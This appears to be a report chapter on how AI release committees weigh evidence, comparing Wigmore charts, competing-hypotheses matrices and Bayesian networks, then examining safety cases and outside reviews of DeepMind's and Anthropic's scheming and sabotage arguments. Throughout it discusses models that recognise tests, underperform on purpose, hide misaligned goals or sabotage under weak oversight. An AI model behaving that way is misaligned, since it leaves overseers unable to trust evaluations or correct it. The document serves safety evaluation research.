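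The trial doesn't prove that AI fails to help novices, though a reviewer who favours release might cite it as proof. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 18.8% of participants without AI and 40.4% of those with it to finish the core tasks, but only nine of the 153 did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial had a 64% chance of finding no significant difference if AI doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if AI had no effect. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 divided by 0.95, or 0.67, so a finding of no significant difference should reduce the odds of a doubling by only a third. For a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the ratio is 0.28. The full data provide a little more evidence than that finding alone, since the group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure.

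Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members grew cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves more caution, but it suggests that "no help" and "a very large effect" are both poor summaries of the trial.

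A reviewer who favours holding back a model might rely on the computer tasks instead, and overestimate what the users could do in a laboratory. Participants in the trial got step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

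The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one measured whether AI helps novices answer questions and write code, while the other measured whether it helps them carry out physical work. Someone who wanted to make a weapon might need both. Neither study establishes what current models can do, as the trial used models from mid-2025.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biology threshold. This threshold concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. A trial with novices has little bearing on that question and is more relevant to Anthropic's lower threshold, which covers help for people with a basic technical background. Even if the trial produced good evidence, a committee that cited it to support the November judgment would be giving it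 too much weight.

The evidence that did bear on the threshold was mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams used the model to work on two scientific scenarios. No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said the same.

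Those statements deserve less weight because people are poor judges of what they would have managed otherwise. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did. The feasibility scores also depend on judgment, but they do not require anyone to imagine working without the model.

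Mowshowitz agreed that the threshold had not been crossed, but called such decisions "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have changed the answer. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden advance before it happened. Anthropic had options between full release and none. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it offered the same model to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and let vetted organisations apply for access to Mythos.

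The lack of a stated number matters because each side can cite a figure. Research on coherence shifts suggests that a reviewer who leans towards release will come to treat the score of 3 out of 10 as decisive and the 15 days as a measure of convenience. It also suggests that a reviewer who leans against release will come to see a model that saves experts weeks of work and whose only remaining weakness is its judgment. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's reviewers reasoned in either way.

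## Charts, matrices and networks for laying out evidence

A release committee could write down how each figure bears on the decision before it argues about whether a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 should count for more than an estimate of 15 working days. Lawyers, intelligence analysts and statisticians have each developed a layout for this. A Wigmore chart is a diagram of inferences, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses uses a matrix, and a Bayesian network is a diagram from which software calculates a probability.

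The invented deployment case is small enough to lay out as a chart, a matrix and a network. A reviewer starts with a 10% probability that a model will cause serious harm, and should hold the model if that probability rises above 25%. They then receive a clean evaluation, an alarming red-team transcript and an internal sign that the model recognises tests. The probability rises to 21% if they treat the items as independent, and to 32% if they allow for the effect of test recognition on the clean evaluation.

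### Wigmore's chart

John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law, published his chart method in 1913 to help judges and lawyers work out the combined effect of a large body of mixed evidence. The person drawing the chart first lists and numbers every proposition in the case, from single items of evidence up to the fact in dispute. They then draw an arrow for each inference from one proposition to another. Other symbols mark propositions that deny a fact or offer another explanation for an item of evidence. Finally, they record how strongly they believe each proposition, using dots for belief and question marks for doubt. Safety-case diagrams have much the same parts.

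For the invented case, the list might look like this:

| No. | Proposition | Place in the chart | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model will cause serious harm | Conclusion | Undecided |
| 2 | The model behaves safely in ordinary use | Denies 1 | Weak |
| 3 | The model passed the evaluation | Evidence for 2 | Very strong |
| 4 | Models behave in use as they do in tests | Assumption behind the step from 3 to 2 | Weak |
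| 5 | The model recognises tests | Explains 3 without 2 | Strong |
| 6 | Researchers found an internal sign of this | Evidence for 5 | Very strong |
| 7 | The model does harmful things when users push it | Supports 1 | Strong |
| 8 | Red-teamers obtained an alarming transcript | Evidence for 7 | Very strong |
| 9 | The red-teamers led the model into a role-play | Explains 8 without 7 | Weak |

The model passed the evaluation, but that may not mean it will behave safely in use. The chart has a separate line for the assumption that connects the two. A list of good and bad signs would put the clean evaluation on one side and test recognition on the other, and a reader could easily miss that test recognition weakens the evaluation as evidence. The chart's arrows also show that another clean evaluation would add little, because it would depend on the same assumption.

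The chart has no rule for combining the marks, so two reviewers could agree on every line and still disagree about whether to release the model. Wigmore accepted this, since he did not mean the chart to prove "what our belief ought to be". The 10% starting probability is also easy to leave out, because it comes from general knowledge rather than an item in the file. A careful reviewer could add "few models cause serious harm" as an assumption, but would still have to judge how much weight to give it.

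### A trial with French magistrates

Wigmore designed his charts for judges, but Leclerc, Vergès and Vial (2022) note in *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool* that there is no evidence that judges ever relied on them. Scholars had mostly used the charts to analyse cases already decided. The three researchers simplified the method and taught it to 15 magistrates from the Lyon and Grenoble courts of appeal, using the complete files of two real criminal cases.

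In their version, evidence supports "relevant facts", which support five to ten "decisive facts". The judge reaches a verdict from the decisive facts alone.

In the first case, a man who had been stabbed several times named his neighbour, Mr Lambert, as the attacker. Nobody else saw the attacker, the victim had taken drugs, and there was no known motive. One court convicted Lambert, but a higher court acquitted him. The magistrates had to decide the case before their training began, and they were divided too. Two thirds thought Lambert guilty. In the second case, the police suspected a hotel chambermaid, Ms Caro, of stealing a €30,000 watch.

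Without a chart, the magistrates tended to list points for the prosecution and points for the defence. Drawing the chart made them work out how the items affected one another. For example, Caro had gone back into the guest's room. She said she went to close a window, which investigators thought would take about 25 seconds. According to a summary of the corridor's camera recordings, she stayed for two minutes, but a detailed log of the same recordings suggested 18 seconds, which made her explanation plausible. If the magistrates had only made lists, they could easily have counted the summary as a point against her.

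The chart also showed long chains of inference. The police found very few text messages on Caro's phone, concluded that she had deleted the rest, and took this as proof that she was hiding her guilt. Only the first step came directly from the phone. The second depended on an assumption about how much a 19-year-old texts, and the third on one about why people delete messages. Leclerc and colleagues found that having such steps on paper made judgments easier to write, especially acquittals for lack of evidence. A judge could point out, for instance, that there was direct evidence that Caro entered the room but none that she took the watch.

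The main drawback was the time the method took. Even simple cases could produce more than 100 items, and the researchers concluded that French courts could not use the method routinely. An AI company makes far fewer release decisions than a court issues judgments, so it could more easily use the method for a few difficult ones.

Missing evidence was a more serious problem. The police never found the knife used on Lambert's neighbour, and they did not follow up a report that someone had left the building and got into a green car. Both gaps made some magistrates doubt Lambert's guilt. The chart had no place for these gaps because it starts from the evidence in the file. A release committee could likewise draw a complete chart of its evidence and still overlook a dangerous capability that nobody had tested.

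The method did not prevent bias either. The researchers' own chart of the stabbing had six decisive facts for the prosecution and three for the defence, two of which they had marked as doubtful. Some magistrates accused them of choosing facts that favoured a conviction. Others objected to the wording. The researchers had written that Lambert "may have been present" because his phone placed him near the scene. One magistrate replied that either he was present or he was not, but writing "he was present" would have assumed the point in dispute.

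Reviewers of AI models would face the same difficulty. Line 7 of the invented chart, "the model does harmful things when users push it", could equally read "the model wrote harmful text during a role-play". The transcript supports either wording, but the first makes it seem natural to hold the model back, and the second to release it.

The trial had no comparison group and no case with a known answer. The researchers relied on observation, discussions and questionnaires, so the reported gain in rigour is based on their impressions of people they had taught. Their findings about bias are more convincing because they went against the researchers' hope that the method would help judges avoid it.

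### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the CIA, devised the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to protect analysts from confirmation bias. Evidence that fits a favourite hypothesis may fit several others just as well, so the analyst lists all the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, then works along each row, judging how consistent that item is with each hypothesis. Only inconsistency counts towards the result, because Heuer thought that evidence could refute a hypothesis but never confirm it.

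*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes the scoring in a widely used software version. The analyst first rates each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low. An item that is inconsistent with a hypothesis then adds between 0.5 and 2 points against it, and a very inconsistent item adds between 1 and 4. Neutral or consistent items score 0. The hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks as the most probable.

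A reviewer might fill in the matrix for the invented case like this:

| Evidence | Credibility / relevance | Model is harmful | Model is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean evaluation | High / high | Inconsistent (−2) | Consistent (0) |
| Alarming transcript | Medium / high | Consistent (0) | Inconsistent (−1.5) |
| Sign that the model recognises tests | Medium / medium | Consistent (0) | Consistent (0) |
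| Total | | −2 | −1.5 |

"Harmless" ranks first, and it is the more probable hypothesis, at 68%. But the ranking is right by luck, because the matrix leaves out the 10% starting probability of harm. If the reviewer had started at 50%, the same evidence would have made harm 81% probable, and the totals would have been the same. A release committee also needs to know whether the probability of harm is above 25%, and a ranking doesn't show this, since a hypothesis that ranks second can be well above that.

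The sign that the model recognised the test scores zero because harmless models often show it too, but it is also the reason to distrust the clean evaluation. A reviewer who realises this could lower the evaluation's credibility from high to low, which would change the total against "harmful" to −1 and move that hypothesis into first place. The method allows this change but doesn't prompt anyone to make it. If a second clean evaluation arrives and the reviewer rates it like the first, the evaluation points against "harmful" double to −4, as though the two results were independent.

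ACH is most useful when it prompts a reviewer to think of another hypothesis. Suppose the reviewer divides "harmful" into models that behave the same way in tests and models that behave well only in tests. The matrix then shows that the clean evaluation is inconsistent with the first kind but not the second. But no other item counts against the second kind either, so it scores 0 and ranks first, although its probability cannot be more than 32%. ACH can therefore encourage narrative bias, because a hypothesis invented to fit all the evidence will always score well, however improbable it was to begin with.

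### How ACH performed in tests

Karvetski and Mandel randomly assigned 227 Canadian university graduates to use ACH or no particular method. The participants judged whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. For each suspect, they had a background check and reports from two informants, with ratings of how much to trust each informant.

Beforehand, participants stated how likely each kind of source was to be right. The average answer was 83% for a "completely reliable" informant with "completely credible" information, and 44% for an informant whose reliability nobody could judge and whose information was "possibly true". The researchers used each person's answers to calculate what that person should have concluded. Because the cases had no true answer, the researchers could check whether people's judgments were consistent with one another but not whether they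 were accurate.

ACH gave no advantage on any of their measures:

- The six cases formed three pairs with the same evidence but the labels switched, so a consistent person would simply switch the two probabilities. The answers differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.
- The probabilities of "gang member" and "street artist" should have added up to 100%. In both groups they added up to more, with averages between 113% and 121% depending on the strength of the evidence.
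- Both groups were too cautious. After the researchers rescaled the answers to add up to 100%, they were an average of 13 points away from 50%. The participants' own ratings of the sources implied 33 points.
- People's final choice matched the hypothesis to which they had given the higher probability only 74% of the time, with no reliable difference between the groups.

The researchers also checked how ACH users scored worthless evidence, such as a claim from an informant whom the participant thought equally likely to be right or wrong. Such a claim should have had no effect, but in the matrix it had about a third of the effect of a claim that was certain to be true. A reviewer could make the same mistake by entering a pass on an evaluation as inconsistent with harm because it sounds reassuring, even though harmful and harmless models pass that evaluation equally often.

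Part of the trouble may be that ACH has no definition of "consistent". Different analysts may use it to rate how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, or how well the two seem to match. Only the first of these is one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio.

Earlier experiments summarised by Karvetski and Mandel were no more encouraging. In a 2018 experiment, professional intelligence analysts told to use ACH gave less consistent probabilities than analysts who were not, and were marginally less accurate. They were also less likely to use relevant base rates, as one would expect, since the ACH matrix has no place for them.

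In another experiment, people judged several hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their probabilities became less consistent, and when the researchers combined several people's answers, those given before using ACH were more accurate than those given after. Participants also tended to score two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence. This error became more common when the researchers made the overlap more obvious, perhaps because people copied the pattern of ratings from one row to the next.

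Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. A 2008 experiment found that ACH users gave weight to irrelevant evidence as often as other people did, but it split only 24 participants among four conditions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

Supporters of ACH could fairly object that Karvetski and Mandel's participants were not analysts and had only brief instructions. The researchers also supplied both hypotheses, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which may be its main benefit in a deployment review. The case against the scores is stronger, because they did not help in any of these experiments and the results with professional analysts were also poor.

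A committee could keep the columns but drop the totals, and have members state how probable each item of evidence is under each hypothesis instead of rating its consistency. A little training might make this practical. Across eight problems in a 2015 study by Mandel, only 53% of intelligence analysts always chose the hypothesis to which they had given the higher probability. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did.

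### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, each claim is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. A person supplies the probability of each claim for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. Software then calculates the probability of the conclusion.

The invented case needs four nodes: harm, test recognition, the clean evaluation and the alarming transcript. Arrows run from harm to the other three, because harmful and harmless models differ in how often they produce each item. One more arrow runs from test recognition to the evaluation. The reviewer has already estimated a 10% probability of harm, a 60% or 40% chance of the sign (for harmful and harmless models respectively) and a 60% or 20% chance of the transcript. Because two arrows lead to the evaluation, it needs four probabilities:

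| | Model shows the sign | Model does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful model passes | 90% | 50% |
| Harmless model passes | 95% | 95% |

The probability that the model is harmful and all three items appear is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.0324. The probability that it is harmless and all three appear is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.0684. Given all three items, the probability that the model is harmful is therefore 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0684), or about 32%.

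The reviewer can then change one finding and recalculate. The probability of harm would be 10% if researchers had looked for the sign of test recognition and not found it, and 21% if they had never looked. The search could therefore change the decision, which is a good reason to ask for it before the committee meets. Neither the chart nor the matrix gives a reviewer this information.

The network also keeps the reviewer from giving the second clean evaluation too much weight. If the reviewer connects it to test recognition in the same way as the first and gives it the same four probabilities, the result falls only from 32% to 31%. Counting it as independent evidence would lower the result to 20%.

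### Whether networks reduce bias

In theory, a Bayesian network could help people who judge individual pieces of evidence fairly soundly but whose overall judgment leans one way. Schweizer (2019) tested this on role-induced bias in *De-biasing role induced bias using Bayesian networks*. The decision-makers supplied the probabilities themselves, and Schweizer found that evaluating the evidence with the network reduced the bias, which had largely resisted earlier attempts to remove it.

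An earlier experiment in Erfurt, Germany, illustrates how a network can do this, although none of its participants had a side to argue. The analysis covered 98 students, who read a version of the theft case from the research on coherence shifts. They gave a verdict and an overall probability of guilt, then answered questions about each item of evidence, such as how likely a technician would be to report seeing the suspect leave the office if he had left, and if he had not. They then gave their overall probability again. The researcher entered each student's answers into a network, which needed 22 probabilities instead of the 2,047 it would have needed without the simplifying arrows.

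| Average probability of guilt | Students who convicted | Students who acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | 80.4% | 45.0% |
| Overall judgment after the questions | 75.7% | 45.1% |
| Network, counting the uncalled witness | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Network, leaving out the uncalled witness | 50.5% | 40.5% |

The two groups mostly agreed about the strength of the individual items but drew very different conclusions from them. The suspect never asked his sister-in-law to confirm that she had given him the money to pay off his debt. Whether or not the network included this uncalled witness, the gap between the two groups shrank from 35 points to 10 or fewer. Answering the questions had little effect on the students' own overall judgments, so the improvement came from the calculation.

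The groups' agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they were accurate, because nobody knows whether the right answer was nearer 40% or 70%. Including or excluding the uncalled witness changed the results by about 20 points, more than the remaining 6-point gap between the groups. The calculated probabilities also varied more from person to person than the students' own judgments did. Given that variation, the gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so a moderate difference between the groups could have remained.

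### Bad numbers and missing arrows

A network cannot correct a biased estimate entered into it. If a reviewer who favours release puts the chance that a harmless model would produce the alarming transcript at 30% instead of 20%, the probability of harm falls from 32% to 24%, and the model is released. The Erfurt students who convicted gave similar estimates to those who acquitted, but they had no job, product or colleagues to defend.

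Estimates near 0 or 100% are especially risky. A reviewer might say that a harmless model would "hardly ever" write such a transcript. If this means 1%, the network gives a 90% probability of harm, and if it means 0.1%, the network gives 99%. Most people would struggle to say which they meant. Many students in Erfurt answered 0% or 100%, and the researcher had to exclude 16 people because their answers implied that the evidence in the case was impossible. Nearly a third of Karvetski and Mandel's participants gave at least one answer of 0 or 100% when they rated the sources.

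Errors in the diagram can matter just as much. Without the arrow from test recognition to the evaluation, the reviewer's estimate would return to 21%. The Erfurt experiment could not test for such errors, because all the students used a network that the researcher had drawn. When Hampson and van Leeuwen each modelled the same robbery verdict, one took 3.1 hours and the other 9.5, and their diagrams differed greatly in size and structure. A release committee would have to settle such differences before it could compare results.

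The software will also turn a doubtful estimate into a very precise answer. In the network that van Leeuwen and Hampson later built together, the probability of guilt was 78% before they added the witness who had recognised her former partner only after learning the defendant's name. Her evidence raised it to 99.8%. A judge who saw only the final figure would not know how much it depended on her. Calculating each item's likelihood ratio separately showed the modellers that her evidence counted for too much. Adding the evidence one item at a time also showed them that a witness's report of a neck tattoo, which the defendant does not have, made almost no difference. Once a network exists, a release committee could run both checks with little extra work.

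Courts and committees that don't want to use numbers could try a checklist. In *Combatting bayesian criticism*, Hampson turns the main principles of Bayesian reasoning into a sequence of questions for judges. The questions are meant to catch errors such as ignoring base rates, treating dependent items as independent and skipping steps in a chain of inference. In the invented case, a question about dependence could help the reviewer notice that test recognition weakens the clean evaluation, but not work out by how much. Hampson leaves it to future research to test whether the checklist improves decisions.

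### Drawing the chart after forming a view

The French magistrates had decided the stabbing case before they learned how to chart it. Members of release committees may often start to lean one way long before anyone lays out the evidence, because they read results as they arrive. By the time the evidence is charted, a coherence shift may already have changed how they rate each item.

A Wigmore chart offers little protection against this, because its belief marks record the ratings that shift. A member who leans towards release may give the clean evaluation two dots and the transcript a question mark. The finished chart then looks like independent support for the decision, even though it partly reflects that member's leaning. Consistency ratings in a matrix have the same weakness, which may be why ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in Whitesmith's research.

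The results from Erfurt are more hopeful. Those students also gave their verdict first, so if their estimates for single items had shifted as far as their overall judgments, the network would have reproduced the 35-point gap. It didn't, perhaps because even students who had voted to convict had to say how probable each item would be if the suspect were innocent. Students who convicted did tend to rate items as slightly stronger than students who acquitted did, but this included evidence in the suspect's favour, which they would have rated as weaker if their estimates had shifted towards guilt.

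A chart drawn late can also help other people detect a shift. Suppose a reviewer has received a customer's complaint instead of the sign that the model recognized the test, and now trusts the clean evaluation less. To record this on a chart, the reviewer must name a reason the test result might not carry over to ordinary use. The complaint gives no such reason, so a colleague can see that the reviewer has discounted the evaluation without one. In a network, the reviewer would connect the complaint only to harm, and adding it would leave the evaluation's probabilities unchanged.

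This protection disappears if reviewers adjust the probabilities until the network gives the answer they expected. When van Leeuwen and Hampson's network conflicted with their intuition, they assumed that the network was wrong, though they acknowledged that their intuition might have been. There were good reasons to distrust the network's result, such as a witness who changed her account. A reviewer who dislikes a 32% probability of harm should have to say which estimate is wrong, and give a reason that would still hold if the result had been 20%.

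## Safety cases and what an outside review of one found

A safety case starts from the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use, whereas a Wigmore chart starts from the evidence in the file. The writer of a safety case works out what else must be true for the conclusion to hold, so a missing test appears as a claim with no evidence under it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The aerospace, car and healthcare industries now use them too.

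### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case diagram starts with a top claim, such as "this model cannot cause severe harm". Below it are the sub-claims that would establish it, which the author keeps dividing until each is narrow enough for a test result or a document to support. Each step also needs an argument for why the lower level supports the upper one. Without that argument, readers have to guess why a low score on some tasks means that a model lacks an ability.

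A defeater is a specific doubt that would break one of these steps if true. It can be a reason to think a claim is false, or it can only weaken the support for the claim, for example when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. The author should answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Critics can also combine defeaters into a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case doesn't establish its conclusion. A counter-case can succeed even if the system is safe.

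People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports that view. The students whom Engel and Glöckner assigned a side played down contrary evidence, even though they had no commercial interest in the outcome. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) adopted a remedy that they credit to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which the reviewer tries to show that the system is not safe. They call this a powerful way to counter the confirmation bias of the safety case's author, but they did not test it against a neutral review. Assigning the reviewer a side may also bias the reviewer's judgements.

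### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Arguing from inability avoids the harder task of proving that the model has no harmful goals. The case concerns two abilities. Stealth is acting without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is knowing facts about oneself and one's setting and being able to use them. The argument has two branches:

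1. A misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm.
2. The model lacks at least one of the two, because it failed tests of them.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%, so the second branch is 96% certain. But suppose half of each 20% doubt comes from a single problem that would make both judgements wrong, such as the model deliberately doing badly on tests. The chance that both are wrong is then about 11%.

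Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining the published case, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft of the review near the end, but otherwise took little part.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which are stricter than those normally applied to a research paper. They praised it for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses.

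### The first reading

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the points the team later developed, and the reviewers could see that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety engineering spotted more problems at this stage.

After six weeks of structured work, the team returned to the notes and found several significant points that it had not developed. For example, the case covered only whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to, and it treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do. A team that had gone straight to the structured steps might have missed these points.

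This comparison between reading with and without structure is imperfect. The reviewers had studied safety-case methods the week before, so they already knew what to look for. They also judged their own early notes in hindsight.

### Checking the logic

Two reviewers each checked one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. Their final list has 20 defeaters, each attached to the claim it challenges. DeepMind had already noted 10 of them in its paper.

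DeepMind had collected objections to its safety case as well as support for it. According to the reviewers, DeepMind called these objections, or "defeaters", important but still expected the case to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. DeepMind may have had reasons that it didn't publish.

Several of the other defeaters concerned what DeepMind had claimed. The diagram's top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the text DeepMind argued only about harm through scheming, and in the abstract it used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". A committee that looked only at the diagram would think DeepMind had shown more than it had tried to show. DeepMind also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more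 than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

The reviewers also thought a model with only one of the two abilities might still cause severe harm, so they recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both. In the invented example, this stricter requirement would cut the reader's confidence from 96% to 64% with the same test results.

### Looking for counter-examples

DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to succeed. The diagram labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it. A label like this can hide a gap in an argument that a diagram could otherwise reveal.

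The reviewers then looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. Their examples included two software failures that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

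The CrowdStrike outage refutes the literal claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both examples are weaker evidence against what DeepMind probably meant, because they were accidents and its argument concerned deliberate sabotage. They still show that a single bad change can do enormous damage once it gets through ordinary checks.

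### Weighing the tests

For each claim, two reviewers compared how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They graded the support in five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than as a likelihood ratio.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
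| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The evidence therefore moderately supported narrow claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro performed on these tests, but only weakly supported the claims that matter for deployment.

One reason was that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on the same problem, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose a model that lacks the ability is twice as likely to fail each test as one that has it. Eleven independent failures would then multiply the odds that the model lacks it by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only 8.

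A model could also fail these tests because it was bad at using tools or stopped too soon. The tests mostly examined the model by itself, but people would use it with instructions, memory and software tools that might make up for some of its weaknesses.

The reviewers gave no likelihood ratios because the probabilities would be highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to real use. The two people who did the weighing found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they called its outputs "not directly useful". They still recommended trying it if time permits.

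Subjectivity is the weakest of these reasons, since choosing between "weak" and "moderate" is subjective too. The third reason is stronger. Suppose 90% of models that lack an ability fail the tests for it. If 30% of models that have the ability also fail, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 3, but if 80% of them do, the ratio is about 1.1. Reviewers can't tell from the test results which figure is right. A single ratio would mostly reflect their guess, although a range would have shown a committee how much depended on that guess.

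A committee could also misread a grade of "weak confirmation" that a model lacks a dangerous ability as meaning that the model probably has it. If there was already a 95% chance that the model lacked the ability, evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 would raise that chance to 97%.

### Three counter-cases

The first counter-case was that DeepMind's tests could not show that the abilities were absent. It combined six objections, any one of which would be enough if strong. One was that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed. Another was that safety engineers typically require systems capable of severe harm to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no known method can demonstrate by observing behaviour alone. Even with perfectly realistic tests, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure.

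That objection applies to every current model, so it can't help a committee choose between them. It is better read as a reason to demand other kinds of evidence as well. Some of the six objections also overlap, such as the objection that the model may have underperformed on purpose and the objection that it may have had situational awareness and chosen not to act on it. Counting these separately repeats the mistake that the reviewers found in the 11 tests.

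The reviewers also judged some evidence more harshly in the counter-case than in the weighing exercise. In the exercise, they thought two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim little support, but in the counter-case they counted the same two tests as weak evidence against it. This may be loose wording, but one would expect this kind of shift from people trying to show that a system is unsafe.

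The second counter-case challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work or how quickly they could step in, and a model can produce more work than people can check. The third counter-case was that product tests are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind the product. For example, reviewers need to know whether old results still apply after an update, and whether anyone has the authority to stop a release.

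The review makes a good case that DeepMind's published argument was too weak to justify a deployment decision. The review team worked from documents and didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the review provides little evidence that the model could scheme.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which resemble safety cases, and usually had more access than the Gemini reviewers did. For each major claim, METR judges separately whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is sound and whether it agrees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows why separate judgments are useful. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found significant problems in the reasoning behind it.

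METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A committee deciding whether to release a model cannot have that evidence. METR was also uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic had reported that none of 16 staff surveyed thought the model could be made into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic questioned only the people who gave worrying answers, it could correct overestimates of the model's ability but not underestimates.

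Access also gave METR unpublished information. Anthropic told it that a worrying experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR then worried slightly less about that result, but slightly more about undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Both changes were reasonable, because the problems were evidence about how reliable Anthropic's experiments were.

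In an earlier case, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on what its models wrote in their reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The number of issues on METR's list fell from 23 to 12 as both documents were revised.

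This access had limits. When METR published that first review, it had been able to interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers. Anthropic could veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review, but only had METR reword one minor point. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

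METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions in both sabotage reviews, while the Gemini reviewers found DeepMind's argument inadequate. Better access may explain some of this difference, but the two groups also had different aims. METR assessed whether the conclusion was true as well as whether the report supported it, and the Gemini team looked for flaws in the argument.

### Criticisms of safety cases

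Feakins and colleagues support the use of safety cases but argue that AI developers have adopted the term without most of the practice. In aerospace, engineers build the case from the start of design and maintain it until they retire the system. Work on AI safety cases has mostly focused on deployment, when a developer argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

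Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. A case written after a committee has begun to lean towards release could become paper safety.

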